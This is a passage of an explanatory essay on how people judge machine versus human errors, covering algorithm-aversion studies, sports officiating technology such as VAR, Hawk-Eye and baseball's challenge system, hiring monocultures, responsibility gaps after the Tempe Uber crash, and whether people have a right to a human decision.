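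Dietvorst and Bharti tested this by offering participants two models with the same average performance. Participants preferred the one with the better chance of a near-perfect forecast, even though it was more likely to be far off. Both options were models, so a dislike of machines can't explain the choice. In other experiments, people became more likely to rely on their own predictions as the outcome became harder to predict, even when they recognised that the algorithm was better on average. If judges and doctors behave the same way, they will resist algorithms most where nobody can predict well. Favouring a chance of near-perfection would be dangerous when setting drug doses, where one large error can do far more harm than several small ones.

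This theory doesn't fit the 2015 experiments neatly. In the larger airline study, every group thought the model was more likely than a person to make a perfect prediction. Among participants who thought the model was more likely than they were to do so, 63% bet on it if they hadn't seen it perform and 55% if they had. A hope that people might be perfect can't explain that drop.

The last explanation is that some mistakes look stupid. Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman, in *People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes*, studied errors that even people with little expertise can confidently recognise. These errors put participants off an algorithm more than errors that were just as wrong but harder to spot. This was true of a model that made numerical estimates and a language model that solved reasoning problems. They also found signs of the same effect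 when they repeated an influential experiment on algorithm aversion.

In two of their four experiments, participants avoided another person after a blatant mistake much as they avoided the algorithm. Some of the apparent double standard may therefore come from the kinds of mistakes machines make. Suppose claims software handles most difficult cases well but rejects a man's claim because it has recorded his age as 212. Anyone can see that this is absurd, but few claimants would notice if a caseworker misread a complicated rule.

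### How common the aversion is

Two large reviews have combined the research on people's attitudes to AI in general, not only their reactions to its mistakes, so they are most useful as evidence about whether people prefer a human in the first place.

*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) pooled 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. People preferred AI when they thought it more capable than humans and saw no need for personal treatment (d = 0.27). Otherwise they preferred humans (d = −0.50). Like Hedges' g, d expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations. If opinions follow a bell curve, a d of −0.50 means the average opinion of the human is more favourable than about 69% of opinions of the AI.

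People prefer whatever they think is more capable, but capability isn't enough if they also want someone to consider their particular circumstances. They might welcome software that calculates a pension, for instance, but object if it decides whether an ill person is fit to work, even if they believe it is more accurate than a doctor.

*Not all AI is created equal* (2025) pooled 440 results on consumers' responses to AI, from 76,142 participants, and found a small average aversion (d = −0.21). Responses were more negative in areas such as transport and public safety than in business. Robots received the most negative responses, whereas *AI aversion or appreciation?* found stronger appreciation for robots than for algorithms without a body. The average for "AI" therefore depends a good deal on which studies a review includes.

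*Not all AI is created equal* found that aversion to AI was weaker in more realistic studies. The aversion also declined over two decades and was close to zero in the most recent years, with the clearest change in how people rated AI's competence and performance. Tariq and colleagues' experiments suggest one reason, which is that people may become more forgiving of algorithms as their use becomes normal. But AI also improved a great deal over the same period, so people may simply have noticed it making fewer mistakes.

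## Referees, umpires and line judges

Sport has tried several ways of combining people and machines. It is easier to study than courts or hospitals because cameras often show within seconds whether a call was right, whereas nobody finds out what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Players and fans also make their opinions of these arrangements clear.

Courts and hospitals can learn only so much from sports officiating. A player may lose a match because of a wrong call, but rarely their liberty or health. A wrong call also helps one side as much as it hurts the other, whereas in a benefit office wrongful refusals can do more harm than wrongful approvals. And if a rule doesn't suit an automated system, the sport's governing body can rewrite it.

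### Football's video referees

In football, people review other people's decisions. A video assistant referee (VAR) watches the match on screens and can advise the referee to change a decision, sometimes after the referee has looked at a replay on a pitchside monitor. Players can't ask for a review. FIFA, the world governing body, even recommends a yellow card for players who gesture for one, according to Front Office Sports' *Fans Are Waging War on VAR. Can the Tech Survive the Backlash?*

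*Video assistant referees (VAR)* (2021) covered 2,195 matches in 13 countries. Video officials checked 9,732 incidents, which led to 795 reviews, or about one every three matches. Accuracy rose from 92.1% to 98.3%, a net reduction in errors of nearly four fifths, but football's rule-making body, IFAB, helped fund the research.

Accuracy is also harder to define for fouls than for offsides. Front Office Sports reported that when Tom Webb, a researcher at Coventry University, showed elite referees footage of tackles, they split evenly on whether the tackles were fouls. For decisions like these, an "accurate" call may be little more than one that other experts agree with.

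The median review took 62 seconds when the referee went to the monitor and 15 seconds when he didn't. Front Office Sports describes far longer reviews, which stopped an English match for more than five and a half minutes and a Norwegian one for more than ten.

In a YouGov poll, 47% of football fans thought VAR had a positive impact and 46% a negative one. They were also more likely to want less technology in their own sport: 43% wanted VAR to play a smaller role, compared with 14% of rugby fans, 8% of tennis fans and 4% of cricket fans who wanted less technology in theirs. Only 6% of the football fans opposed technology in sport altogether, so most of the critics seem to object to VAR in particular.

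Supporters have had more influence where they own the clubs. Members hold a majority stake in Swedish clubs, and by 2024 Sweden's league was the only major one in Europe to have decided against VAR. Norwegian clubs voted to introduce it for the 2023 season, and fans later threw hundreds of pastries onto a pitch in protest. In March 2025, the Norwegian federation's annual meeting voted to keep VAR. In England, where supporters have much less power, the Premier League's clubs voted 19 to one against scrapping it.

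These votes partly reflect who the delay inconveniences. Fans in the stadium wait, often without seeing the replay that viewers at home can watch. Front Office Sports reports that Swedish top-division clubs earned more from tickets and refreshments than from broadcasting in 2023, while Manchester City earned about four times as much from broadcasting as from attendance.

At the 2026 World Cup, VAR intervened 44 times in the group stage and changed 42 decisions, according to Diário da Região's *VAR aparece mais nesta Copa e muda decisão do juiz em 95%* (2026). VAR normally intervenes only when the video officials already disagree with the referee, so the 95% figure doesn't measure how often referees were wrong. Of the 44 interventions, 21 corrected corner kicks, which the rules had not allowed VAR to do before. The other 23 came in 72 matches, a rate close to that of the 2018 tournament, which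 had 20 in 64 matches, according to Dawn's *FIFA's embrace of technology backfires in controversy-riven World Cup* (2026).

One decision that caused anger came when Egypt were leading Argentina 1–0 and scored again. The referee disallowed the goal after VAR alerted him to an Egyptian player stepping on an opponent's foot more than 80 metres away, and Egypt lost 3–2. Two former referees disagreed about whether the foul and the goal belonged to the same attack (Western News, 2026). FIFA sets no time or distance limit on an attack, so a better replay couldn't have settled the question.

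Replays can also distort a referee's judgement. Western News describes a study in which 88 elite referees imposed harsher punishments when they watched incidents in slow motion rather than at normal speed.

### Tennis without line judges

Line judges made the calls at Wimbledon until 2024, and from 2007 players could challenge a call and ask for a replay. In 2025 the club replaced the line judges with Hawk-Eye, a system of cameras that tracks the ball and automatically calls when it is out. The Australian and US Opens were already fully automated, while the French Open still used line judges, according to eNCA's *Wimbledon line-calling tech malfunctions* (2025).

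In a fourth-round match that year, someone switched the system off by mistake on one side of Centre Court. Gulf News' *Wimbledon apologises to Pavlyuchenkova and Kartal for line-call error* reports that the system missed three calls. The chair umpire made the first two himself, unaware that it was off. On the third, Anastasia Pavlyuchenkova was one point from winning the game when her opponent, Sonay Kartal, hit a ball clearly out. No call came, and the umpire had the point replayed. Kartal won the game, though Pavlyuchenkova won the match. Fendrich (2025), in *Wimbledon blames human error for glaring mistake by electronic system*, reports that Pavlyuchenkova said the umpire told her afterwards he had thought the ball was out.

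The system makes no sound when a ball is in, so when it is switched off, it seems to be working and calling every ball in. The umpire was a human on the loop, with the authority to make the call himself, but he had no line judge to help him, and the two officials who should have told him that the system was down hadn't done so.

The club blamed human error and removed the operators' ability to switch off the tracking by hand. That fixed one problem, but another appeared two days later. A ball boy or girl was still crossing the court when Taylor Fritz began to serve, so the system missed the start of the point. It then treated a later shot by Fritz as a serve and called "fault", although the ball was in.

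RNZ's *I prefer line umpires, says Khachanov, after another Wimbledon error* (2025) reports that his opponent, Karen Khachanov, preferred line umpires. He felt "too alone" on court without them and thought that electronic calls should contain no mistakes. Some people in the experiments on forgiving errors also expected machines to be perfect. A line judge would have been very unlikely to make either of Hawk-Eye's two mistakes, but they don't show that it makes more mistakes than line judges did.

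### Baseball's limited appeals

When a baseball batter doesn't swing at a pitch, the umpire decides whether it passed through the strike zone, an imaginary area above home plate. If it did, the pitch is a strike, which helps the pitcher; otherwise it is a "ball", which helps the batter. In 2026 Major League Baseball (MLB) began letting the batter, pitcher or catcher appeal to a camera system that measures where the pitch went.

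The player must challenge immediately, without help. The scoreboard then shows the pitch and the strike zone, and the process takes about 15 seconds, according to MLB (2025). Each team starts with two challenges and loses one only when the umpire was right.

Players made 10,557 challenges in the first season, or 4.35 a game, and got 5,686 calls (54%) overturned, KSL reported. That rate overstates how often umpires are wrong, because players mostly challenge calls they believe are wrong. In the first three weeks, they challenged only 2.6% of ball and strike calls, according to CBS Sports' *How the ABS experiment has worked so far in the majors*.

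FanGraphs' *Your Final Pre-Robo-Zone Umpire Accuracy Update* found that umpires got 92.8% of ball and strike calls right in 2025, before players could challenge them. If umpires were as accurate in 2026, about 72 of every 1,000 calls would be wrong. Players would challenge about 26 of the 1,000 and win 14, so challenges would correct only about a fifth of the errors.

If the machine called every pitch, it would correct most of the others too. After testing both systems in Triple-A, the highest minor league, MLB said it chose challenges partly because players strongly preferred them to full automation. Its surveys support the claim. MLB (2026) gives the results of a 2023 survey, ESPN's *ABS challenge system set to fully be used in Triple-A* reports figures from a 2024 memo, and Michigan Public's *MLB will allow players to challenge balls and strikes starting in 2026* (2025) describes a later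 poll.

| Who answered | Challenges | Human umpires only | Full automation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Triple-A players and coaches, 2023 | 60% | 24% | 16% |
| Team personnel, 2024 memo | 61% | 28% | 11% |
| Fans, 2024 memo | 47% | 30% | 23% |
| Triple-A players and field staff, later poll | 54% | 38% | 8% |

The league did this research itself, and an outside poll was much less favourable. The Athletic asked 134 players about the automated system, and 63.4% opposed it while 17.2% supported it, according to Sports Illustrated's *How ABS System Will Change MLB Games After Official Approval*. The results don't necessarily conflict, because a player might want human umpires to make every call but still prefer challenges to full automation. Full automation came last in all of the league's surveys.

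Umpires may prefer full automation to challenges. Rob Manfred, the league's commissioner, said they were more receptive to it because nobody would know what they would have called, whereas a challenge can show 48,000 people that the umpire was wrong (Dodger Blue's *Rob Manfred*, 2025).

The limit on failed challenges makes players more selective. They won 61% of their challenges in the first three innings but only 40% in the ninth, when they have little reason to save one because it is usually the last inning. Catchers, who have the best view of the pitch, won 59%, while batters won 49%.

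The limit on challenges may also change whom people blame. Defector's *For Now, ABS Makes Good Theater* (2026) suggests that a team that wastes its challenges and then suffers from a bad call has only itself to blame. This seems fair in a game, but it would be a terrible way to ration appeals against benefit refusals, where the right to appeal is a legal protection.

### Rules written for human eyes

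The machine's strike zone is a rectangle reaching from 27% to 53.5% of the batter's height. The zone umpires called was more rounded and reached from 24.2% to 55.6% at its extremes, according to MLB's 2026 article. Players had learned to pitch and bat in the umpires' zone, so a machine that measured every pitch perfectly would still change the game.

Baseball America's *Triple-A Pitch Data Shows Robo Ump Strike Zone Didn’t Work As Hoped* (2024) compared midweek Triple-A games from 2023, in which the machine called every pitch, with weekend games that used challenges. Batters walked, which takes four balls, in 12.3% of plate appearances under full automation and 10.5% under challenges. The league narrowed the machine's zone from 19 inches to 17. It also briefly based the zone's height on each batter's stance, then went back to using a percentage of the batter's height but raised the top. In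 July 2024 Manfred said that the definition of the strike zone still needed work, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Robot umpire challenge system could be tested next spring training* (2024).

Football has a similar problem with offside. Roughly, an attacker is offside if he is nearer the opponents' goal line than both the ball and the second-last opponent when a teammate plays the ball. Malik (2019) points out in *VAR, Technology and Human Judgment* that the rule exists mainly to stop attackers gaining an unfair advantage by waiting near the goal. His example is Liverpool's Roberto Firmino, who had a goal disallowed because his armpit was offside. Being ahead by an armpit gives an attacker almost no advantage, and no linesman could reliably have seen it.

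The measurements aren't always precise enough to justify such close decisions either. Researchers at the University of Bath used motion capture to test VAR and found it useful for preventing obvious mistakes but too imprecise to be right every time. Suppose a camera takes 50 pictures a second while an attacker and a defender run in opposite directions at five metres a second each. The gap between them changes by 20 centimetres from one picture to the next, so whether a toe is offside may depend on which picture the official chooses.

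Better sensors reduce this problem but also detect things that nobody would have noticed before. At the 2026 World Cup, Croatia scored a late equaliser against Portugal, but a sensor in the ball had registered a slight touch, possibly by a Croatian player's hair, which made the scorer offside. Croatia lost 2–1. Their captain, Luka Modrić, argued that VAR should leave grey areas alone. But Hallsworth's *Clear and Obvious Errors* recounts how the same kind of sensor helped Sweden against Tunisia. It picked up a touch that the assistant referee had missed, which showed that a disallowed goal was legal. If officials had ignored slight touches, they would have got that decision wrong.

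VAR was originally meant to correct only "clear and obvious" errors. This is like requiring a reviewer to have stronger evidence before she overrides a machine. But officials can disagree about what is obvious. FIFA's head of referees, Pierluigi Collina, said during the World Cup that VAR could intervene over any foul the referee hadn't seen, whether or not it was obvious. Many fans and coaches were still judging VAR by the older standard.

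One option is to build a margin into the offside rule. If attackers were allowed to be 10 centimetres ahead, people would still argue about those who were 11 centimetres ahead, but those players would at least have gained a little ground. Another option is to keep the original decision when the evidence is unclear. Baseball does this in its older video review system, which covers calls such as whether a runner reached base in time. KSL reported that in 2026 officials let the call stand for lack of clear evidence in 28% of these reviews.

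### What goes with acceptance

The three designs differ in several ways that could affect how people feel about them.

| | Football | Tennis at Wimbledon | Baseball |
|---|---|---|---|
| First decision | Referee | Machine | Umpire |
| Who can start a review | Video officials or referee | Chair umpire can step in | Batter, pitcher or catcher |
| Usual time | 62 seconds at the monitor | Immediate call | About 15 seconds |
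| What the crowd learns | Often only the result | The call | Where the pitch went |
| Rule | Partly a matter of judgement | Ball in or out | Zone redefined for the machine |

The best evidence that it matters who starts the review comes from baseball, because people in the same league experienced two systems that used the same cameras, one fully automated and one that let players appeal calls. They preferred the one with player appeals. But full automation also produced more walks, which may be part of why they liked it less.

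People don't always accept a decision just because it is fast, as the complaints at Wimbledon show. Speed probably matters more in football, because it has fewer natural breaks than tennis or baseball and a review can interrupt the celebration of a rare goal.

People also want to see the reason for a decision. When Qatar played Switzerland at the World Cup, officials awarded a penalty after an offside check, but a technical fault kept the usual graphic off the screen. Karanasios, Upreti and Iannacci (2026) report in *VAR was supposed to take the messy human element out of refereeing* that fans and commentators said this made them distrust the technology, even though FIFA said the check had been done properly. Hallsworth was in the stadium when Sweden got their goal back and didn't learn why until the next day. According to UEFA, David Elleray of IFAB has admitted that communication was "the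 one place where we failed".

Football has had little trouble with goal-line technology, which signals to the referee whether the whole ball has crossed the line. Hallsworth considers that problem more or less solved. This may be because the rule suits the machine so well. Comparing goal-line technology with VAR is more informative than comparing football with tennis, because the sport and many of the fans are the same. But goal-line technology is also faster than VAR, so the comparison doesn't show whether the speed or the type of rule made the difference.

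All this evidence is correlational. No sport has changed one of these features while keeping everything else the same, and pollsters asked different people different questions. A league could run a better test quite cheaply, for example by announcing the reason for each VAR decision at a random half of its matches and asking fans at every match whether they thought the decisions were fair.

Even a popular replay system could make referees' first decisions worse. Carl Jungebrand, head of refereeing at basketball's international federation, told a UEFA symposium that its referees had "stopped making decisions" once they could rely on replays. The federation now trains them not to ask for a review.

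## Whether machines should be held to a stricter standard

Karen Khachanov thought electronic line calls should contain no mistakes, although nobody had asked that of line judges. The hospital staff in Copenhagen were less demanding, but they still set a lower error limit for AI than for people. These attitudes may just be bias. They could also be reasonable, if a machine's mistakes are worse than a person's in some way that error rates don't measure.

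### The argument for equal treatment

The argument against a double standard has three premises and a conclusion:

1. What matters to the person harmed is how likely the harm is and how bad it is.
2. The machine makes fewer mistakes than the person it would replace.
3. Nothing else of moral importance differs between them.
4. So we should tolerate the machine's mistakes at least as readily as the person's.

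In *Robophobia* (2022), Woods, a law professor at the University of Arizona, makes the strongest case against holding machines to a stricter standard. He argues that people judge machines in isolation. When a driverless car kills someone, they conclude that driverless cars are dangerous, but he thinks they should ask how many people human drivers would have killed on the same roads. He compares this to refusing a measles vaccine because it carries a small risk, while ignoring the larger risk from measles.

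Woods accepts that people are entitled to prefer a human who performs worse than a machine when they bear the consequences themselves, such as a patient who picks a less effective human surgeon. But he thinks such cases are rare. He imagines a man called Alfred who takes his child to a human doctor, drives himself to work because he distrusts driverless cars, and lends his bank's money on intuition instead of using its algorithm. Alfred's child, the people he drives past and the bank's stakeholders all bear the consequences of his preferences.

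This argument doesn't require people to trust a machine without evidence. Whether a machine makes fewer mistakes depends on the system and the job, and sometimes it doesn't. Woods was convinced by the evidence that bail algorithms are at least as good as judges. The later study of 62 judges in a mid-Atlantic city supports him, but in Dane County, following the algorithm's recommendations would have led to unnecessary bail more often than the judge's decisions did.

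Even if a machine makes fewer mistakes, the argument can fail because the error rate may be a poor measure of harm or because something besides harm may matter.

### Errors that fall on the same people

An average can improve while some people end up worse off. Suppose driverless cars cut road deaths in a region from 1,000 a year to 800, but deaths among cyclists rise from 50 to 100. If a cyclist judges the cars by her own chance of being killed, she has a good reason to oppose them. Woods concedes that policymakers might reasonably reject a machine that is safer overall for this reason, especially if the added harm falls on a group that has been treated badly in the past.

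Errors can also fall repeatedly on the same people when many organisations use the same system. Suppose 100,000 qualified people each apply to the same ten employers. If each employer's staff decide independently, they might wrongly reject 3% of the applicants, with different people rejected by each employer. If all ten employers instead use one system that wrongly rejects the same 2%, those 2,000 people are rejected by every employer.

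| Outcome for 100,000 qualified applicants | Separate staff, 3% error | Shared system, 2% error |
|---|---:|---:|
| Wrongful rejections in total | 30,000 | 20,000 |
| People wrongly rejected at least once | about 26,300 | 2,000 |
| People wrongly rejected by four or more employers | about 15 | 2,000 |
| People wrongly rejected by all ten | 0 | 2,000 |

The shared system makes a third fewer mistakes, and its mistakes affect far fewer people. But someone wrongly rejected by one employer still has nine other chances, while the 2,000 people the shared system wrongly rejects have none. Most people would probably think that losing all ten chances of a job is much more than ten times as bad as losing one. Harm may still depend on likelihood and size, but the size of the harm from one rejection depends on what the other employers do.

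*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of this clustering in real hiring. It uses records of about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers, drawn from pymetrics, a company that has job applicants play online games and uses the results to decide whether to recommend them. Among people who applied for four positions, 10% were recommended for none, and among those who applied for ten, 4% were recommended for none. Both figures are higher than independent decisions would produce.

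The researchers then had pymetrics assess 939 applicants with 495 of its models. Every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 of them, but people don't apply for 495 jobs. In a simulation where people applied more widely than they really had, but not everywhere, they needed 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected for every job below 0.1%. With independent decisions, they would have needed ten.

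These figures count all rejections, not only wrongful ones. Some applicants may have been weak candidates for every job they applied for, which would make rejections cluster even if the software were perfect. Bommasani and colleagues point to an earlier experiment at 108 large American firms, where rejections looked independent. But that experiment used invented CVs designed to be about equally appealing, so it didn't include such weak candidates.

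The ten-employer example also understates the harm human recruiters can do, because they share prejudices. If all ten distrust a foreign name or a long gap in employment, they will reject many of the same applicants. If their errors overlapped completely, they would shut out 3,000 people, and the shared system would be better in every way.

A shared system can harm employers too. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, show this with a model in which two firms hire from the same pool, in random order. In a simplified version, one candidate is outstanding. Each firm's own recruiter would rank her first 60% of the time, and a shared algorithm would do so 80% of the time. Otherwise, each ranks her near the bottom.

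If both firms use their recruiters, one of them hires her 84% of the time, because the second recruiter may notice her if the first misses her. If both use the algorithm, the second firm repeats any mistake the first makes, and she gets a job only 80% of the time. Each firm still has a reason to keep the algorithm, because its own chance of hiring her would fall from 40% to 36% if it alone went back to its recruiter. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that under fairly general conditions, however accurate the recruiters are, an algorithm more accurate than any one of them can create this trap.

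The overall loss may usually be small. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates a limit on how much a hiring market of this general kind can lose, and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare. But a market can fill its jobs well without ever hiring the 2,000 people in the first example.

### Mistakes no person would make

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman proposed that machines should be allowed to make mistakes a person might make, but not mistakes people would find absurd. Grgić-Hlača, Castelluccia and Gummadi, in *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines* (2022), tested how people react to these two kinds of mistake in experiments with a total of 901 participants. The tasks were to judge from a photograph whether someone was over 21, to predict whether a defendant would reoffend, and to guess whether someone on a speed date wanted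 to meet again. Participants answered, saw a program's advice, and could then change their answer.

Some of the programs were equally accurate, but one kind failed where most people also fail and another failed where most people get the answer right. Participants rated the programs with humanlike errors as more useful, accurate and predictable, and were more willing to take those programs' advice when it contradicted their own answer. Yet the programs with strange errors improved participants' accuracy slightly more. Their advice differed from participants' answers more often, which gave participants more chances to correct a mistake.

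An error doesn't seem worse just because it is strange. A man who loses his benefits because software recorded his age as 212 is no worse off than one who loses them because a caseworker misread a complicated rule. The strange mistake may even do less harm, because a reviewer is more likely to notice it.

Errors are harder to prepare for when a machine makes them. A pharmacist knows which mistakes doctors tend to make and looks out for them. A pedestrian who catches a driver's eye can usually assume the driver has seen her, but she has no similar way to tell what a driverless car has detected.

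Strange mistakes also weaken the evidence that a machine is safe. When a learner passes a driving test, the examiner can assume that the learner would recognise someone in a dinosaur costume as a person, even though nobody in a costume crossed the road during the test. The examiner could infer much less from a driverless car passing the same test.

Getting better evidence can take a long time. There is roughly one death for every 100 million miles driven on American roads, so a driverless fleet would have to cover about 300 million miles without killing anyone to show, at the usual 95% confidence level, that it was no worse. Woods agrees that a higher standard for machines can make sense when we lack information about how they perform.

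### Whether a person or a system is easier to correct

In some cases Woods would hold machines to a lower standard than people, because machines are improving faster. He argues that engineers can modify a robot judge that performs badly, which nobody can do to a human judge. He thinks there is a case for allowing driverless cars that are 20% worse than human drivers if they would soon become much better.

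Suppose human drivers kill 1,000 people a year, and driverless cars would kill 1,200 a year for two years and 500 a year after that. The driverless cars would cause 400 extra deaths in the first two years and prevent 500 in the third. But the 400 people never agreed to die for other people's benefit, and the forecast might come from the company selling the cars. Woods says the answer depends on how long the improvement will take. He also cites the Tuskegee study, in which American researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated, as a reason some groups might distrust experiments with new technology. A small trial would teach the engineers less than full deployment, but it would put fewer people at risk.

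One repair to a system can correct every future case, whereas a caseworker who learns that an employer's reports are unreliable may never tell her colleagues. But someone has to notice the fault first and have a reason to fix it. Michigan's software accused people of fraud automatically for nearly two years before the agency stopped it. A caseworker who finds a layoff letter halfway through a file can change her mind. Faulty software repeats its mistake until someone installs an update, and the update may contain new faults that the old safety record doesn't cover.

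Some of a machine's mistakes are also harder to excuse because engineers can repair it. We forgive a tired radiologist partly because nobody can abolish tiredness. If a company knows that its software misreads a certain kind of scan and could fix it in an afternoon, the company is negligent the next time the software misreads one, even if the software is still more accurate than the radiologist.

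### Who answers for the harm

The premise that nothing else of moral importance differs between human and machine decisions is open to another kind of objection, which would apply even if the machine's errors were rarer, evenly spread and easy to foresee. The objection is partly about blame and partly about reasons and mercy, which bear on whether people have a right to a human decision.

In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) started from the ordinary rule that a machine's maker or operator is responsible for what it does. If a car's brakes fail despite proper maintenance, we blame the manufacturer rather than the driver, who had no control over them. Matthias argued that machines which learn create a new problem, because even the manufacturer can't predict how they will behave. He concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept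 a responsibility gap, in which nobody can fairly be blamed for some harms.

*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) applies a similar argument to war. Suppose an autonomous weapon does something that we would call a war crime if a soldier did it. The designers built it to make its own choices, so they didn't choose this act. The officer who sent it out couldn't control what it did next. Danaher (2017), in *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, quotes Sparrow as saying that punishing the machine is impossible. Sparrow holds that a just war requires someone who can justly answer for the deaths in it, so he concludes that using these weapons is unethical.

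His conclusion doesn't depend on how often the weapon errs. It would rule out even a weapon that killed half as many civilians as soldiers do, which shows how much weight he puts on blame. The civilians it would spare might reasonably care more about surviving than about whether someone could be held responsible for their deaths.

Critics also deny that the responsibility gap exists. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the military chain of command already provides a way to settle who is responsible for what an autonomous weapon does. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* also rejects Sparrow's argument and denies that autonomous weapons are wrong in principle.

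Designers and commanders can be answerable for what a machine does without predicting each act. A designer may not know which mistakes a learning system will make, but she knows it will make some. She can answer for how she tested it, and the commander can answer for where he used it and whether he kept a way to stop it. Similarly, we blame the owner of a dangerous dog when it bites a child, even if he couldn't have known which child it would bite.

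That leaves cases where everyone took proper care and the machine still killed someone. Nobody is to blame for those deaths, but the same is true when a careful driver has an unforeseeable heart attack and hits a pedestrian. The victim's family may still need money, and a law can make the company pay without proof that it was at fault.

In practice, the bigger difficulty may be that the people responsible are powerful. The Irish Times (2023) reported Matthias's view that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple, along with rich people who can afford to ignore the rules. Michigan's false fraud charges fit this view better than they fit his original theory. It was clear who had bought the software and laid off the staff, but the people it accused waited nearly nine years for a settlement.

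### The driver in Tempe

Sometimes the wrong person is blamed. M. C. Elish, who coined the term "moral crumple zone", studied accidents such as the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. She found that public accounts focused on the operators' errors, although the operators had only limited control over the automated systems.

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat to take over if the software failed. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design didn't allow for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while Uber's software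 was in control. It had also cut the staff in each test car from two to one.

The investigators concluded that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. They also criticised Uber for managing safety badly and doing too little to keep its operators alert. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable, but they charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

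Vasquez and Uber both deserved blame, though only Vasquez got a criminal record. Jovchevski and colleagues associate negligence with following a machine without checking readily available evidence, and Vasquez could have seen the evidence through the windscreen. But Uber had given one person the job of watching a machine that nearly always worked, 35 years after Bainbridge warned that people can't do this for long.

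Woods cites research by Awad and others which found that when a driver and an automated car both make mistakes, people blame the driver more. The double standard can therefore favour the machine and benefit the companies behind it. The Tempe crash is also weak evidence about cars with no driver. Woods describes a view that a fully automated car is safer than a human driver, while a human supervising a partly automated car is less safe than either.

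### What it costs to refuse a better machine

If a machine really is safer than people, a stricter standard that keeps it out of use causes avoidable harm. Suppose human drivers kill 1,000 people a year in a region and driverless cars would kill 800, spread across the population in the same way. If the regulator requires driverless cars to kill at most half as many people as human drivers do, the cars stay off the road and 200 more people die each year than if they had been allowed.

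The principle that killing is worse than failing to save gives a regulator little reason to choose human drivers who kill 1,000 people over a machine that kills 800. Some would say the principle makes approving the machine worse, but the regulator licenses human drivers as well, so it permits deaths whichever it chooses.

The 200 deaths are easy to ignore because nobody can say which people a safer car would have saved. The people affected are easier to identify in a bail court, where the files name each defendant the judge jailed against the algorithm's advice. In the mid-Atlantic study, some of these defendants would almost certainly have come back to court and stayed out of trouble.

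### When a stricter threshold is the right remedy

A stricter error threshold for machines makes sense when the ordinary comparison between a machine and a person underestimates the harm, which can happen in three situations.

When evidence is thin, a regulator can require the machine's measured error rate to be well below the human one, since the true rate may be higher than the measured one. The margin should shrink as evidence accumulates. The Copenhagen department had just seen its software misdiagnose the first patient, so its 6.8% limit on AI errors was a sensible precaution. But if the software read thousands of X-rays and its error rate settled at 9%, keeping the limit would mean going back to people who are wrong in 10% to 14% of cases.

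A system that replaces many independent people should match what they achieve together. In the hiring example, the shared algorithm needs to find the outstanding candidate more than 84% of the time, not just more than the 60% a single recruiter achieves.

The threshold should also apply to each group that the machine could put at greater risk, such as the cyclists. Overall averages can hide differences between groups. Across all jobs, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, which meets the American guideline that a group's rate should be at least four-fifths of the most successful group's. But when Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, about one in ten failed to meet the guideline for Black applicants.

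The other objections call for something else, because fewer errors wouldn't solve the problem.

| Problem | Why a lower error rate isn't enough | Better remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Every employer rejects the same people | At 0.1% error, 100 of the 100,000 still have no chance | Different systems, or a second look by a person |
| Nobody would expect the mistake | Rare errors can still catch people unprepared | Wider testing, and warnings about known failures |
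| A known fault keeps recurring | The average can look good while the fault remains | A duty to monitor and repair |
| Nobody answers for the harm | The remaining victims still have nobody to turn to | A named person in charge, and compensation without proof of fault |
| The nearest person takes the blame | Rarer failures are harder to watch for | A job that a person can actually do, and liability for the company |

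Using different systems can help a great deal even if none of them is more accurate. Suppose there are five hiring models, each of which wrongly rejects a different 2% of applicants, and each employer picks one at random for every application. The total number of wrongful rejections stays at about 20,000, but practically nobody is rejected by all ten employers. Real models would do less well. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that different language models tend to err together, so ten employers who buy models from ten companies may still turn away many of the same people.

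## Whether people have a right to a human decision

Suppose a state builds a machine that judges criminal cases. It makes fewer errors than any human judge, its errors don't fall more heavily on any group, and it gives reasons for every ruling. It sentences a man to six years in prison for robbery. He can't argue that a human judge would probably have been more accurate, but he may still feel that a machine had no right to sentence him.

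Many governments seem to agree with him. *The right to human decision* (2026) lists the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union and the United States among those that have endorsed a right to have a person review important automated decisions and make the final choice. Together, the governments on its list have authority over most of the world's population. But they endorsed the right largely in ethics guidelines, and their endorsement doesn't explain why Daniel should want a person to make the final choice when a machine is right more often.

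### Being heard and answered

Daniel's first possible complaint is that nobody listened to him. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) traces this objection to the legal philosopher Lon Fuller, who thought courts differ from other ways of settling disputes because the people affected take part, by offering evidence and arguments for a decision in their favour. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron adds that a hearing treats someone as a person with his own view of how the law applies to what he did.

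A low error rate doesn't answer this complaint. The machine might predict the correct sentence from the case file before Daniel speaks. If nothing he said could have changed the result, he had no real hearing, even if the result was right.

The printed reasons may not help either. Some systems decide with a model too complicated for anyone to follow, then generate the explanation with a second, simpler model that approximates the first. Daniel might read that he got six years because he carried a knife, when the sentence depended mostly on his address. To answer him properly, the machine has to give the reasons the decision was actually based on.

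The best reply is that human judges often fail this test too. The bail judges in the mid-Atlantic study had usually decided before the hearing began. A judge's written reasons can also leave out a prejudice that she doesn't know she has. The machine is easier to check, because Daniel's lawyer could run the case again without the knife and see whether the sentence changes, which nobody can do with a judge.

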